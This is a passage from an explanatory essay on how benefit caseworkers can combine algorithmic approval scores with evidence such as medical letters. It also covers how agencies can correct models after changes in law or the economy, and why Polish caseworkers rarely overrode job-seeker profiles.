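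The caseworker needs the letter's likelihood ratio among claims with the same model inputs as this one. Suppose that among people with the claimant's diagnosis, age and work record, such letters appear in 40% of approved claims and 20% of refused ones. The score already accounts for half of the letter's force, and the remaining ratio is 40/20 = 2. The odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 2 = 3, a predicted rate of 75%. If the score already accounted for all of the letter's force, the ratio would be 1 and the rate would stay at 60%.

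So the same letter can justify anything from no change to a rise of 26 points, depending on what information the model already uses. Only the agency can tell the caseworker what the model uses, so the caseworker can't find the right figure by reading the letter more carefully.

### When the letter settles the claim

The caseworker doesn't need this arithmetic if the letter itself meets the legal test. Suppose the law grants the benefit to anyone whom a specialist has examined and found unable to stand for more than ten minutes, and the letter records exactly that finding. The caseworker should check that the letter is genuine and covers the right dates, and then approve the claim, even if the claimant's score was 5%. It would be a mistake to report an 86% chance instead. The other 14% are past claims that officials refused despite a letter, perhaps because the letters were vaguer or the officials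 were wrong, and those refusals have no bearing on a claimant who has met the criteria.

Recht draws a related distinction: a computer that checks someone's income against the threshold for a tax credit isn't predicting anything.

The broken leg comes close to this kind of case. Lowering the prediction for Glotz from 90% to 1% requires a likelihood ratio of about 1 in 900, which is far stronger evidence than almost any medical letter provides. A physical obstacle or a legal rule can be that decisive.

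Many criteria leave more room for judgement, such as whether someone with her limitations could do a different job. For these criteria, the letter is evidence but doesn't settle the question. The adjusted rate can help the caseworker see whether a refusal would be unusual, or whether to pay for another report before deciding the claim.

### Why splitting the difference fails

People who receive an estimate from an algorithm seem to use a simpler method than Bayes' rule. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) proposed that people average their own estimate with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm about the same weight every time, whether or not they have useful information that it lacks. The researchers call this naïve advice-weighting. In an online experiment, they showed participants an algorithm's predictions and asked them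 to predict demand for 20 products. Participants leaned towards a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

A constant weight gives the caseworker's judgement too much influence in some cases and too little in others. If a file contains only the form, the model might predict 60% while a caseworker who has read the same form has a gut feeling of 40%. The caseworker has no extra information, so the best estimate is 60%, but an even average gives 50%.

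In the warehouse worker's case, suppose the caseworker knows that the agency approves 45% of all disability claims and that the letter has a likelihood ratio of 4. Starting from 45%, the caseworker gets odds of 0.82 × 4 = 3.3, or about 77%. The model gives 60% without the letter. Averaging the two equally gives about 68%. If the model's inputs reflect none of the information in the letter, the correct estimate starts from the model's 60% and has odds of 1.5 × 4 = 6, or about 86%, which is higher than both the caseworker's estimate and the model's.

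The model's inputs raise her predicted rate from 45% to 60%, and the letter separately raises it from 45% to 77%. She has both advantages, so the right estimate, 86%, is higher than either. No weighted average of 60% and 77% can reach it. Averaging is a sensible way to combine two noisy measurements of the same thing, but here the caseworker and the model have different evidence.

In a second experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, telling participants which inputs the algorithm used cut their prediction error by 25%, even when the algorithm's workings stayed hidden. An agency could do the same by adding a line under the score: "Uses age, diagnosis, last occupation and length of work history. Does not use medical letters." The caseworker would then know that the score already includes the claimant's occupation but not the medical letter. The line would help less with double counting, because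 it wouldn't show that the diagnosis already carries some of the information in the letter.

The size of the effect may be different for caseworkers, because the participants were predicting sales in an online study, while a caseworker decides about a person under legal criteria, often in a hurry. But the arithmetic behind the effect still applies, because anyone who gives a score the same weight on every file will rely on it too much on some files and too little on others.

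### Asking only for the adjustment

In a third experiment, the researchers tried to move participants away from averaging. They had participants decide how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction using only information the algorithm lacked. Error fell by 34%.

In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (2021), Ibrahim, Kim and Tong had already worked out why this might help. They compared two ways an organisation might question a person whose judgement will feed into an algorithm. It can ask what the person predicts, as is usual, or how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that the person has and the algorithm doesn't use.

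Their argument is based on random error, meaning that the same person would give different answers to the same case on different days. A caseworker who estimates the warehouse worker's chances from scratch has to weigh her age, her occupation and the letter, and will weigh each somewhat inconsistently. The model treats age and occupation the same way every time, so asking the caseworker to weigh them again adds random error without adding information.

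Suppose, as an invented example, that a caseworker's handling of the facts on the form varies by about 10 points from day to day, and their reading of letters by about 5. If the two are unrelated, a full estimate varies by about 11 points (the square root of 10² + 5²), while the adjustment alone varies by 5. If letters are harder to judge and readings of them vary by 15 points, the full estimate varies by about 18 and the adjustment by 15, so asking only for the adjustment helps much less. Ibrahim and colleagues derived this pattern mathematically. They also showed that the gap disappears for a perfectly consistent forecaster, and their experiments with students and paid online workers supported the predictions.

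For the warehouse worker, the caseworker would ask how much more common a letter like this is among approved claims with her inputs than among refused claims with the same inputs. This is hard to judge, and most people are not used to thinking in ratios. A cruder scale, such as "no change, somewhat more likely, much more likely", would lose some precision but keep the useful requirement that the caseworker name something outside the model's inputs.

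A caseworker who has already decided to approve a claim can also exaggerate the adjustment to get that result. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) gives this risk as a reason for not studying systems that collect the person's judgement first and then combine it with the algorithm's.

### How good advice can make decisions worse

The strongest evidence that people double count comes from medicine. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz ran an experiment in which radiologists made diagnoses with help from an AI, and compared the results with what Bayes' rule would recommend. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and ignored the correlation between the two. The economists concluded that, unless someone can correct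 these mistakes, each case should go to either a radiologist or the AI, but rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

Ignoring the correlation between two judgements makes their agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give an example in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases, and each wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. If the two use unrelated evidence and both raise a flag, the chance rises to 83%. But if both rely on the same features of the same X-ray and always agree, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the flags as independent would estimate 83% in both cases.

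Amin and colleagues turn this into a general model. In the model, the AI uses some of the clues about a case and the person has some. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The modelled person knows how reliable each source is. Their only mistake is to treat the AI's estimate as independent of what they already know, so they count the shared clues twice.

If the overlap is below one half, seeing the AI's estimate always improves the person's accuracy, however weak the AI is. Above one half, it helps only if the AI is strong enough:

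AI's strength > (2 × overlap − 1) × (strength of prior knowledge + strength of the person's information)

Strength here means statistical precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. A weak AI whose information largely overlaps with the person's adds little and mainly leads the person to count the same clues twice. A stronger AI adds enough new information to outweigh this double counting.

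The table applies these formulas to a caseworker whose own information is exactly as strong as what anyone would know before opening the file. It shows the strength of the model's information as a multiple of the caseworker's.

| Share of the model's clues the caseworker already has | Seeing the score helps the caseworker when the model's strength is | The model alone beats a caseworker who sees the score when its strength is |
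|---|---|---|
| 40% | any amount | above about 1.7 |
| 60% | above 0.4 | above about 1.2 |
| 80% | above 1.2 | above about 0.95 |

At 60% overlap, a caseworker with a score does better than either one alone within a range of about 0.4 to 1.2. At 80% there is no such range. The caseworker should then work without the score if the model is weaker than the caseworker. If the model is stronger, its estimate alone is the most accurate.

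A caseworker who mainly rereads the application form has a high overlap with a model that uses the same form, while one who spends the time on medical letters has a low overlap. An agency could therefore reduce the overlap by steering caseworkers towards documents the model doesn't use. Amin and colleagues suggest changing the model instead, by training AI systems to predict what people miss. That might reduce double counting, but the score would no longer be an approval rate for similar claims, so a caseworker couldn't use it as the starting point for Bayes' rule.

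The model is theoretical and assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that people make only one kind of mistake, so the 40% and 60% rows are not forecasts for a real office. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to future research.

Real people make other mistakes, which differ between settings. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky had online participants judge whether statements were true or false with the help of an AI's probability estimates. When the AI was confident, participants would have done better by following it. They gave the AI about the right weight but were overconfident in their own information. Earlier work, including the radiology study, had instead attributed such mistakes to too little confidence in the AI. Radiologists may therefore need evidence of how good the AI is, whereas the online participants needed evidence of how often they themselves were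 wrong.

The fact-checking study also gave more support for showing people a score. When a person had to make every decision, as in most benefit offices, seeing the AI's probability significantly improved accuracy, and a three-level signal worked about as well as the exact figure. When the AI could instead decide the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest added almost nothing. The participants were laypeople checking facts with known answers, so the result doesn't show that caseworkers would benefit too, but it is evidence against treating the radiology result as a general rule that people and algorithms should work separately.

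### When the model reads the case notes

All the calculations so far treat the specialist's letter as evidence outside the model, but whether it has to stay outside depends on the technology. In 1954 a formula could use only what someone had already turned into numbers. Recht points out that large language models, the AI behind chatbots, can now process detailed electronic health records, so the range of machine-readable evidence keeps growing. An agency could use a language model to read the letter and feed the result into the score.

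*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of language models on case notes at a large Canadian child welfare agency. The agency was worried that caseworkers stayed involved with some families longer than necessary. Each family has a service plan with goals, such as a father learning to control his anger, and caseworkers write running notes on visits and conversations. The researchers used the language model Llama 3.1 and software that groups text by topic to find notes relevant to the goals. They checked the language model's output against labels they had assigned by hand, and they ran everything locally because the notes are sensitive.

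The tools could signal progress on a case or a departure from the plan, which might help workers notice gaps. They missed developments that take social work training to recognise, which is where the workers most wanted help. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and much stronger models now exist, so some of those failures may already be out of date, but even a stronger model can't recover what nobody wrote down. Moon and colleagues were tracking progress in child welfare cases, not predicting benefit decisions, so their study shows that part of a case file is now usable as data but not how much it would improve a score.

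If the benefit agency added letters to its model, the warehouse worker's score would rise from 60% to about 86%, or odds of 6 to 1. A caseworker who didn't know about the change might read the letter, apply the old ratio of 4 and arrive at odds of 24 to 1, or 96%. That figure would be too high because it would count the letter twice.

Amin and colleagues expect overlap to stay fairly stable as an AI gets better at using the same kinds of data, and to shift when it gains access to new kinds. Letters and case notes are new kinds of data, and caseworkers spend much of their time reading them, so giving a model access to them could increase overlap while also improving the model.

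Reading the whole file would also make it harder to tell caseworkers what the model uses. Four fields from a form can be listed on one line of the screen. If the software reads the whole file, the agency can only list "everything in the file", and caseworkers can't tell from that whether the model gave a letter any weight or misread a key sentence. The agency can at least show which documents the software had read, and when. If the score is from Monday and a letter arrived on Wednesday, a caseworker who can see both dates knows that the score doesn't reflect the letter.

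Caseworkers can also count their own opinion twice if the software uses their notes. Suppose a caseworker speaks to the claimant on Tuesday and writes "seems genuine, clearly in pain". On Thursday the software processes the note, and the score goes up. The caseworker then takes the higher score as independent support, when it partly reflects their own note.

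## What should happen when the rules or the economy change?

A new regulation or a recession can make a model's figures wrong for thousands of claims at once, whereas a specialist's letter changes the estimate for only one. The right correction depends on whether different people are applying, the overall approval rate has moved while the evidence means what it did before, or the rule that links evidence to outcome has changed.

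### Three causes of the same fall in approvals

Suppose an agency awards a hardship grant, and its model scores every claim at either 60% or 20%. In an ordinary year, 750 of every 1,000 claims score 60% and 250 score 20%. The model is calibrated, so officials approve 450 of the high-scoring claims and 50 of the low-scoring ones, or 50% overall. The next year they approve only 35% of claims.

Approvals may have fallen because different people are applying. If only 375 of every 1,000 claims now score 60% and the other 625 score 20%, officials approve 225 + 125 = 350 without treating anyone differently. The scores are still right, so the agency should not change them.

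Alternatively, a false rumour about the grant may have attracted many people who don't qualify and whose forms look just like those of earlier unsuccessful applicants. Successful applicants' forms look the same as before. Each score now has more refusals per approval, so both scores are too high.

Or the government may have abolished one of the grounds for the grant. Claims that rely on that ground now fail, while other claims are as strong as before.

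### Correcting for a new overall rate

In the rumour case, an exact formula corrects the scores. Statisticians call it prior correction:

new odds = old odds × (new overall odds ÷ old overall odds)

An overall rate of 50% means odds of 1, and 35% means odds of 0.35/0.65 = 0.54. A score of 60% means odds of 1.5, so the corrected odds are 1.5 × 0.54 = 0.81, a rate of about 45%. The 20% score falls to about 12%.

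This correction applies Bayes' rule, replacing the old overall odds in the score but keeping the likelihood ratio of the facts on the form. Counting claims gives the same answer. In the ordinary year, 90% of approved claims and 60% of refused claims had a score of 60%. If those shares hold the next year, 315 of the 350 approved claims and 390 of the 650 refused claims will have that score. Of these 705 claims, the 315 approved ones make up about 45%.

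The formula assumes that those shares still hold. If the rumour spread mainly among students, their claims are now weaker, but the formula would lower pensioners' scores even though pensioners' claims are about as strong as before.

The adjustment would also do damage if the approval rate fell only because different people were applying. Officials would still be approving 60% of the claims that scored 60%, but the agency would be showing 45% for those claims. This would count the fall twice, because the new applicants' lower scores already account for it.

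The correction multiplies every claim's odds by the same number, so it never changes the order of claims. An employment office that fills 300 training places from the top of a ranked list would choose the same people with or without it. But an agency that recommends approval at 50% and above would stop recommending claims that scored 60% before the correction.

For an entitlement, the agency also needs to know why the rate fell. Officials may have become stricter even though the law has not changed. The corrected scores would then predict refusals accurately, which helps the agency plan for appeals, but they would not justify refusing someone who meets the criteria.

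### When the law abolishes a ground for approval

Suppose a model gave 100 past claims the same score, and officials approved 60 of them. Thirty of those approvals rested on a ground that the law has since abolished. The other 30 came from the remaining 70 claims, none of which relied on that ground. If the same 100 people applied today, officials would approve 30 of them, so an agency that corrected only the average would show 30% for everyone. That score would be wrong for all 100 people, because the true rates are 0% for the 30 who relied on the old ground and 30/70, or about 43%, for the other 70.

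No other single figure works either, because the rate is 0% for some claims and 43% for others. The agency has to separate the claims by ground, which it can do only if its records show why officials approved each one. Even then, 0% may be too low. An official who finds one valid ground has little reason to look for a second, so some of the 30 might have qualified another way. If ten of them could have, the rate for that group is 33%, but the agency would have to review the old files to find out.

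The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, for example, which became US law on 4 July 2025, widened the work rules in SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme. Adults covered by these rules can receive only three months of benefits in three years unless they work or train for about 80 hours a month or have an exemption. The Act raised the upper age limit for the rules from 54 to 64, extended them to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older, and ended exemptions for veterans, homeless people and young adults who have left foster care.

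A model trained on records from before SNAP's time limit changed would overestimate the chance that an unemployed, childless 58-year-old will still be receiving benefits in a year, because the old limit didn't cover people of that age. Its estimate for a 70-year-old could still be right, because neither the old limit nor the new one applies at that age. Lowering every estimate by the average fall in the caseload would leave the first too high and make the second too low.

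Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, poses a harder problem. The Act requires non-exempt adults aged 19 to 64 who are covered through the programme's expansion to show 80 hours a month of work or similar activity. Most states have until 1 January 2027 to start. Outside a few state schemes, older Medicaid records contain no refusals for working too few hours, so a model re-estimated on them can't predict who will fail the new test. Where a state has payroll data, it can check hours against those instead.

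### How an agency can tell the changes apart

An agency usually knows when the law has changed, because it has to write new guidance. It can estimate the effect before the new rule starts by having officials re-decide a few hundred old claims under that rule. This takes staff time, but it gives the agency the records to build a new model without waiting a year.

Nobody announces a change in who applies, so the agency has to look for one. It can compare the scores of new applications with those of old ones as soon as they arrive. Once officials have decided enough of the new claims, it can also check the approval rate at each score. In the hardship grant example, the results would look like this:

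| What has changed | Approved among claims scored 60% | Approved among claims scored 20% | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Different people apply | 60% | 20% | 35% |
| Overall rate moves, evidence means the same | 45% | 12% | 35% |
| A ground is abolished | Depends on the ground | Depends on the ground | 35% |

About 100 decided claims with a given score are just enough to distinguish a rate of 60% from one of 45%, because the margin of error is about 10 points. The agency should then repeat the check by age, region and ground for approval, which requires many more claims. If the odds have fallen by the same proportion in every group, prior correction is appropriate. If the fall is concentrated in one group, the link between evidence and outcome has probably changed. Early results can mislead because officials often decide the simplest claims first, so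 the agency should compare them with results for older claims at the same number of weeks after application.

Another method is to rebuild the model on recent data and compare it with the old one. Ireland did this with its Probability of Exit model, which estimates a new job-seeker's chance of leaving the unemployment register within 12 months. *Predicting the probability of long-term unemployment and recalibrating Ireland's statistical profiling model* (McGuinness, Redmond and colleagues, 2022) compared models based on claims from 2006 and 2018. Most factors changed the estimate in the same direction in both years. Literacy problems and an earlier long spell of unemployment lowered the estimated chance of leaving, and very good health raised it.

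The size of the effects changed much more. Compared with being under 25, being 55 or over lowered a woman's chance of leaving the register by about 7 percentage points in 2006 and about 41 points in 2018. Willingness to move for a job helped predict men's chances in 2006 but not in 2018.

One effect even reversed between the two periods. Other things equal, people who had claimed unemployment benefit in the previous five years were more likely to leave the register in 2006 but less likely to in 2018. The reversal may come from how the researchers chose the 2018 sample rather than from a change in the labour market. They left out people who returned to the register after leaving it and people who left for reasons other than a job. When they put those people back, the 2018 effect was positive, as it had been in 2006. An agency that wants to know whether conditions have changed therefore has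 to define the outcome the same way in both periods.

The 2018 models classified about 77% of men and 78% of women correctly, compared with 69% and 70% for the 2006 models. But each model was tested on claimants from its own period, and the narrower 2018 sample was easier to predict. An agency deciding whether to replace a model needs to run the old model on recent claimants instead and count its mistakes.

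### Why models lag behind

A change in practice affects a model's scores only after the agency has collected enough new decisions and re-estimated the model. The Social Security Administration updates its Quick Disability Determination model to reflect recent applicants, which helps when different people apply. But if examiners began this year to give proper weight to a kind of evidence they used to discount, the model would keep scoring claims with that evidence too low until it was re-estimated with enough of the better decisions.

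How long a model takes to catch up with a change depends partly on the result it predicts. Because US disability appeals can take years, a model trained on final decisions would lag further behind than one trained on first decisions. Employment services have a similar problem, because they have to wait a year to find out whether someone stays out of work that long. UWV (2018), the agency that runs the Dutch employment service, reports that the service's model was re-tuned in 2018 using data on people who became unemployed in 2014 and 2015. The updated model was therefore already about three years behind the labour market.

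The period that the training data cover also affects how quickly a tool reflects a change. Estonia's tool for employment counsellors went live in October 2020, and its supplier, Nortal, reports that it used the previous five years of unemployment data. Latvia's tool, as McGuinness and colleagues describe it, uses the average time that similar people spent out of work over the previous 27 months, updated with every new registration. If an approval rate dropped suddenly from 50% to 35% and claims arrived evenly, a year later a 27-month average would still be 43%, and a five-year average would be 47%.

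A base rate calculated from a shorter period reflects a change sooner, but it draws on fewer claims and gives more weight to a shock that may soon pass. Many anti-poverty programmes periodically build a new formula from new data alone. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) calls this "memoryless" updating and criticises it for wasting information. As a compromise, it suggests starting from the old estimate and revising it with new data.

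Suppose an agency treats its old 50% approval rate as if it came from 200 claims. After 100 new claims with 35 approvals, the estimate is (100 + 35)/300 = 45%. After 1,000 new claims with 350 approvals, it is 37.5%. This method works well for gradual change. But when the law abolishes a ground, the agency should drop the old rate for the affected claims, because that rate is based on rules that no longer exist.

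Agencies can also use early results in place of final ones. *Learning under random distributional shifts* (2023) tested this on employment records for asylum seekers in the Netherlands, which showed strong signs of change over time. Employment after one year was a good stand-in for employment after two, so a model could learn from recent cases a year sooner. When the researchers artificially broke the link between the two outcomes, one of their three prediction methods became much less accurate, and another lost less accuracy.

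In benefit claims, too, first decisions can stop predicting final ones. In 2024, US judges' approval rates rose while rates at the earlier stages hardly moved, so an agency that relied on first decisions as an early sign would have missed the rise.

Some changes are known years in advance. The Social Security Administration still uses a dictionary of occupations last updated in 1991 to decide whether a disability claimant could do another job. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the agency committed over $300 million to a replacement between 2012 and 2024 but must revise its regulations before it can fully use the new data. Once it does, the same back condition and work history could lead to a different decision, and decades of past decisions would still reflect the old list of jobs. The agency has time before the switch to re-decide a sample of old claims using the new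 data.

### Job-seeker models in the pandemic

In Ireland, the unemployment rate rose from 4.8% in February 2020 to 28.2% in April, counting people on the emergency pandemic payment. The employment service's Probability of Exit model used data from before the 2008 financial crisis. In July 2020, McGuinness and Kelly called the model "arguably no longer appropriate" in *Managing mass unemployment flows during the COVID-19 pandemic*. It was probably much less accurate than it had been, and there was no time to recalibrate it before large numbers of people needed help. Staff also had to fill in almost 20 fields for each claimant, which was impossible with so many claimants.

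They proposed a temporary substitute based mainly on the industry a person had worked in. An industry was high-risk if at least 60% of its workers had lost their jobs, medium-risk at 20% to 59%, and low-risk below that. In accommodation, for example, 40,590 of the 54,000 people who had worked in the industry before the pandemic (75%) were on the emergency payment in May. The employment service could then use age, location and past unemployment to place each person on a risk scale from 1 to 9.

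On these figures, travel agencies were medium-risk, at 23%, and air transport was low-risk, at 7%. McGuinness and Kelly moved both to the high-risk group because they expected travel to be among the last industries to recover. They overruled their own formula, but they made the change once, for everyone in those industries, and explained why.

One weakness of the substitute was that losing a job in a lockdown is different from being unable to find one a year later. Hairdressing and other personal services had the highest rate of job loss, 76.5%, but salons were allowed to reopen on 29 June, and many of their staff may have gone straight back to work. The high-risk industries contained 37.5% of the people on the payment, close to the 39% of new claimants who became long-term unemployed in an earlier Irish sample. This gives some reassurance that the group was about the right size, but doesn't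 show whether it contained the people who would become long-term unemployed.

The Department of Social Protection commissioned a recalibration in 2021, and McGuinness and colleagues published it in October 2022, 27 months after the warning. They used claims from August to October 2018 and followed them until 1 February 2020, just before the pandemic. The researchers noted that unemployment was low in both 2006 and 2018 and that people might leave the register in a different pattern during a recession. But they thought it "very unlikely" that the business cycle would much affect the new model's accuracy, because it relies mainly on things like education and work history. They couldn't test this because their data contain no recession. The new model solved a practical problem from 2020, since a version with only eight questions was as accurate as the full one.

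An outdated model may still be useful for ranking people. According to *Algorithm Profiling in Public Employment Services (PES)* (2023), the Irish model's developers found in a 2014 review that its score measured people's relative disadvantage in the labour market and was unlikely to give their actual probability of long-term unemployment. If a recession lowers everyone's odds of finding work in similar proportion, such a score still ranks people roughly correctly. But the pandemic hit some industries far harder than others, so even the ranking was doubtful.

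Croatia continued to profile its job-seekers during the pandemic, and Interreg Europe's *StAP (Statistically Assisted Profiling)* describes the Croatian tool as essential in that period. Its evidence is that 90% of counsellors found the tool useful, which does not show whether the scores stayed accurate. Estonia introduced its tool in the middle of the crisis. According to the OECD, the first version assessed people when they registered, so a score could go out of date if the local economy worsened a month later.

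Agencies have more often updated their models when they replaced an employment programme. Australia re-estimates its model with each new version of its main programme, as it did in 2015. Sweden's employment service made a major upgrade to its model in 2023, when a new version of its job-support scheme began (Helgesson, 2024, *SPES's Job Seeker Profiling*). The Swedish scores also help determine how much private providers receive for each person, so an outdated model could misdirect money as well as support. Flanders, in Belgium, recalibrates its model automatically.

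Austria's model did stop in 2020, but on legal grounds. According to a document from the Austrian Parliament, the data protection authority banned it that August for lack of a legal basis, and a court overturned the ban in December.

An agency can also test a model before a crisis. Junquera and Kern (2024) compared statistical models with the rules that Catalonia uses to profile job-seekers. They report that their best model was better calibrated than the rules and that its predictions held up in stress tests. Stress tests can cover only the shocks that their designers think to include.

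### Who should make the correction?

Caseworkers often learn of a change before the agency's statisticians do. A caseworker may hear on Monday that a factory closed on Friday, while the model's data won't show it for months. Statisticians may also leave a model unchanged for years. A 2007 review cited by McGuinness and colleagues found that some US states had never updated the job-seeker models they introduced in the 1990s.

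A study in Burkina Faso provides some evidence for local judgement. *A hybrid approach* reports that Hillebrecht and colleagues compared two ways of finding poor households, a formula that estimates poverty from household characteristics and a ranking by the community. The formula was more accurate at first, but its accuracy fell faster, and after a year the community rankings were more accurate. One reason was that communities gave more weight to characteristics that predicted future poverty. But the communities were ranking their own neighbours, whom they presumably knew much better than a caseworker knows a claimant. Their rankings also became less accurate over time, so local knowledge needs updating too.

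Noticing a change is easier than measuring it. A caseworker who decides 20 claims a week needs five weeks to see 100, which is about enough to tell a 35% approval rate from a 50% one. An agency with 500 caseworkers makes that many decisions in about an hour. Caseworkers relying on their own impressions will also adjust by different amounts. After hearing the same news, three of them might lower the same 60% score to 55%, 45% and 30%, so the claimant's chances would depend on which caseworker handled the claim. A central correction is the same for everyone. It also leaves a record of its size, date and reason, so the agency can compare it with later decisions and withdraw it if it is wrong. The agency must be able to do this because a central mistake affects every claim.

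In sales forecasting, companies often start with a statistical forecast and let staff adjust it. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), Robert Fildes and Paul Goodwin examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Staff had adjusted 75% of the forecasts. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference and sometimes reduced it. Lowering a forecast was more likely to help than raising it. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large adjustments did better because they take some nerve, so people usually make them only for a very good reason.

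*On the accuracy of judgmental interventions on forecasting support systems*, a study of 44 products from a UK supplier, found that adjustments improved accuracy, particularly when they were conservative, went in the right direction and didn't overshoot. This result and the finding about large adjustments support the same advice, although they seem to conflict: people should adjust a forecast only when they have real news, and by no more than the news justifies. The OTexts forecasting textbook gives similar advice in *Judgmental adjustments* and recommends requiring people to document and justify each change.

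People also adjust forecasts for worse reasons. In later work on about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, Fildes and Goodwin list a large error in the previous forecast and a bias towards optimism among the possible causes of adjustments. A caseworker whose last refusal was overturned on appeal might be too generous with the next claim, even though the two claims are unrelated.

These forecasters predicted a product's total sales and could soon compare their forecasts with what customers bought. Their work is closer to correcting an agency's overall approval rate than to deciding one person's claim. The research therefore supports having a small central team make occasional, well-documented corrections more than it supports having hundreds of caseworkers adjust scores individually. The preference for lowering forecasts shouldn't carry over to benefit decisions, because it probably reflects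 optimism about sales, and caseworkers may have no such bias or the opposite one.

It is probably best for caseworkers to report changes and for a central team to measure them and correct the scores. If a new rule affects only some claims, the agency should stop showing scores for those claims until it has re-decided a sample of old ones. Caseworkers must apply the new rule from its first day, whatever the model predicts.

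The agency also has to tell caseworkers when it has corrected a score. Suppose the central team has lowered a 60% score to 45%. A caseworker who has heard about the fall in approvals, but not about the correction, might make the same adjustment again and arrive at 30%. The agency could add "Already adjusted for the fall in approvals since April" to the line that lists the model's inputs.

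## How do caseworkers respond to scores in practice?

Some offices almost always follow their software's results, and others almost always set them aside. In Poland's employment service, caseworkers changed fewer than 1 in 100 results. In Douglas County, Colorado, researchers transcribed child-protection meetings covering 207 reports of abuse or neglect and found that scores changed only two decisions. The two agencies differed in how much time staff had, how much work it took to disagree with a result, and whether staff had already reached a view when they saw it.

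### Poland's three profiles

*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three "profiles" from 2014 to 2019. The software took eight facts from existing records, such as age, sex, education and length of unemployment. A caseworker asked 16 more questions aloud and picked the closest answers from fixed lists, which the ministry advised staff not to show to the unemployed person. Each answer earned points towards two totals, one for "distance from the labour market" and one for readiness to work. The software turned the totals into a profile, which the caseworker could accept or change.

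The ministry adjusted the formula until roughly the planned share of people fell into each profile. It did not estimate the points from earlier job-seekers' outcomes, so they were not a predicted rate. The Polish tool is still useful evidence about behaviour, because caseworkers had to either accept the result on their screen or depart from it.

The profile determined what help a person could apply for. The shares in the table are official figures taken from *Poland*, an article by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch.

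| Profile | Share of people | What it opened | What it closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, closest to work | 2% to 5% | Job placement, money to start a business, training vouchers | Most other programmes, except in justified cases |
| II, in between | About two thirds | The widest range of programmes, if the local office could pay for them | Very little |
| III, furthest from work | About 30% | Special programmes and outsourced services, which few offices offered | All regular programmes |

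One office met people in profile II as often as once a week and people in profile III as rarely as twice a year. The rules included no way to appeal against a profile, although some people complained under general administrative law. For someone in profile III, the main protection against a wrong result was therefore the caseworker's power to change it.

### Why Polish caseworkers rarely changed a profile

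According to ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite, caseworkers changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of caseworkers had done so at least once. These figures are consistent because there were on average 234 unemployed people per caseworker in 2014, and 0.58% of 234 is between one and two people. Many caseworkers made an occasional change, but very few can have done so regularly. Later research found a higher rate, but still below 4%.

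Caseworkers accepted the tool's results even though they disliked it. AlgorithmWatch reports that in a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their day-to-day work and 80% wanted the system changed. A later study, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), also found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it.

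Lack of time was one reason. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per required question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Interviews this short gave caseworkers little basis for disagreeing with the total.

Disagreeing with a profile also meant extra work and some personal risk. Caseworkers had to type a justification to change a profile, but not to accept one. The software displayed a warning that it recorded every change, and ministry officials could inspect these records. AlgorithmWatch adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

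Local rules and habits mattered too. In many areas staff treated the computer's result as final, while in others they used it as part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted profiles to suit what the unemployed person wanted. The ministry allowed this variation by telling staff they had the final say, although it was also trying to make decisions more uniform across the country.

Caseworkers also had little to gain from moving someone out of profile III. Offices with better employment results received extra money, which they could pay out as staff bonuses, and this gave staff a reason to concentrate on people likely to find work anyway. One manager called this picking the raisins. Some staff also believed that most people in profile III had registered only to get free health insurance, and one caseworker was glad not to spend time on them.

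*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on caseworkers' oversight under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. For example, the ministry's mixed messages fall under policy, caseloads and bonuses under organisation, and the on-screen warning under technology. Professionalism plausibly includes how far caseworkers see the decision as their own responsibility. Earlier research concentrated on the limits of human attention and reasoning. If the Polish findings are right, training caseworkers to be more sceptical would achieve little while each has 234 people to deal with and must justify every disagreement in writing.

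### Judgement that left no record

The 0.58% leaves out much of the judgement caseworkers used, because they could influence a profile through the answers they entered. One question asked what made it hard for the person to take up work, and none of its 22 possible answers covered homelessness or a criminal record. One caseworker said she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person if she thought employers were put off by the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills" if the problem was hygiene. Caseworkers could also make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III regardless of the points total.

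Other answers depended on conditions the form couldn't record. Someone might be willing to commute three hours a day, but only for good pay, and the caseworker had to decide quickly whether that counted as a yes. Some caseworkers skipped questions when they thought they already knew the answer.

Changes to the answers used to calculate a score are harder to check than changes to the score itself. Caseworkers had to give a written reason for overriding a score, but a doubtful answer looked like any other, and the unemployed person could not see or correct it. Requiring a written reason was presumably meant to make caseworkers accountable, but it probably encouraged some of them to use their judgement when entering the answers, where nobody could review it.

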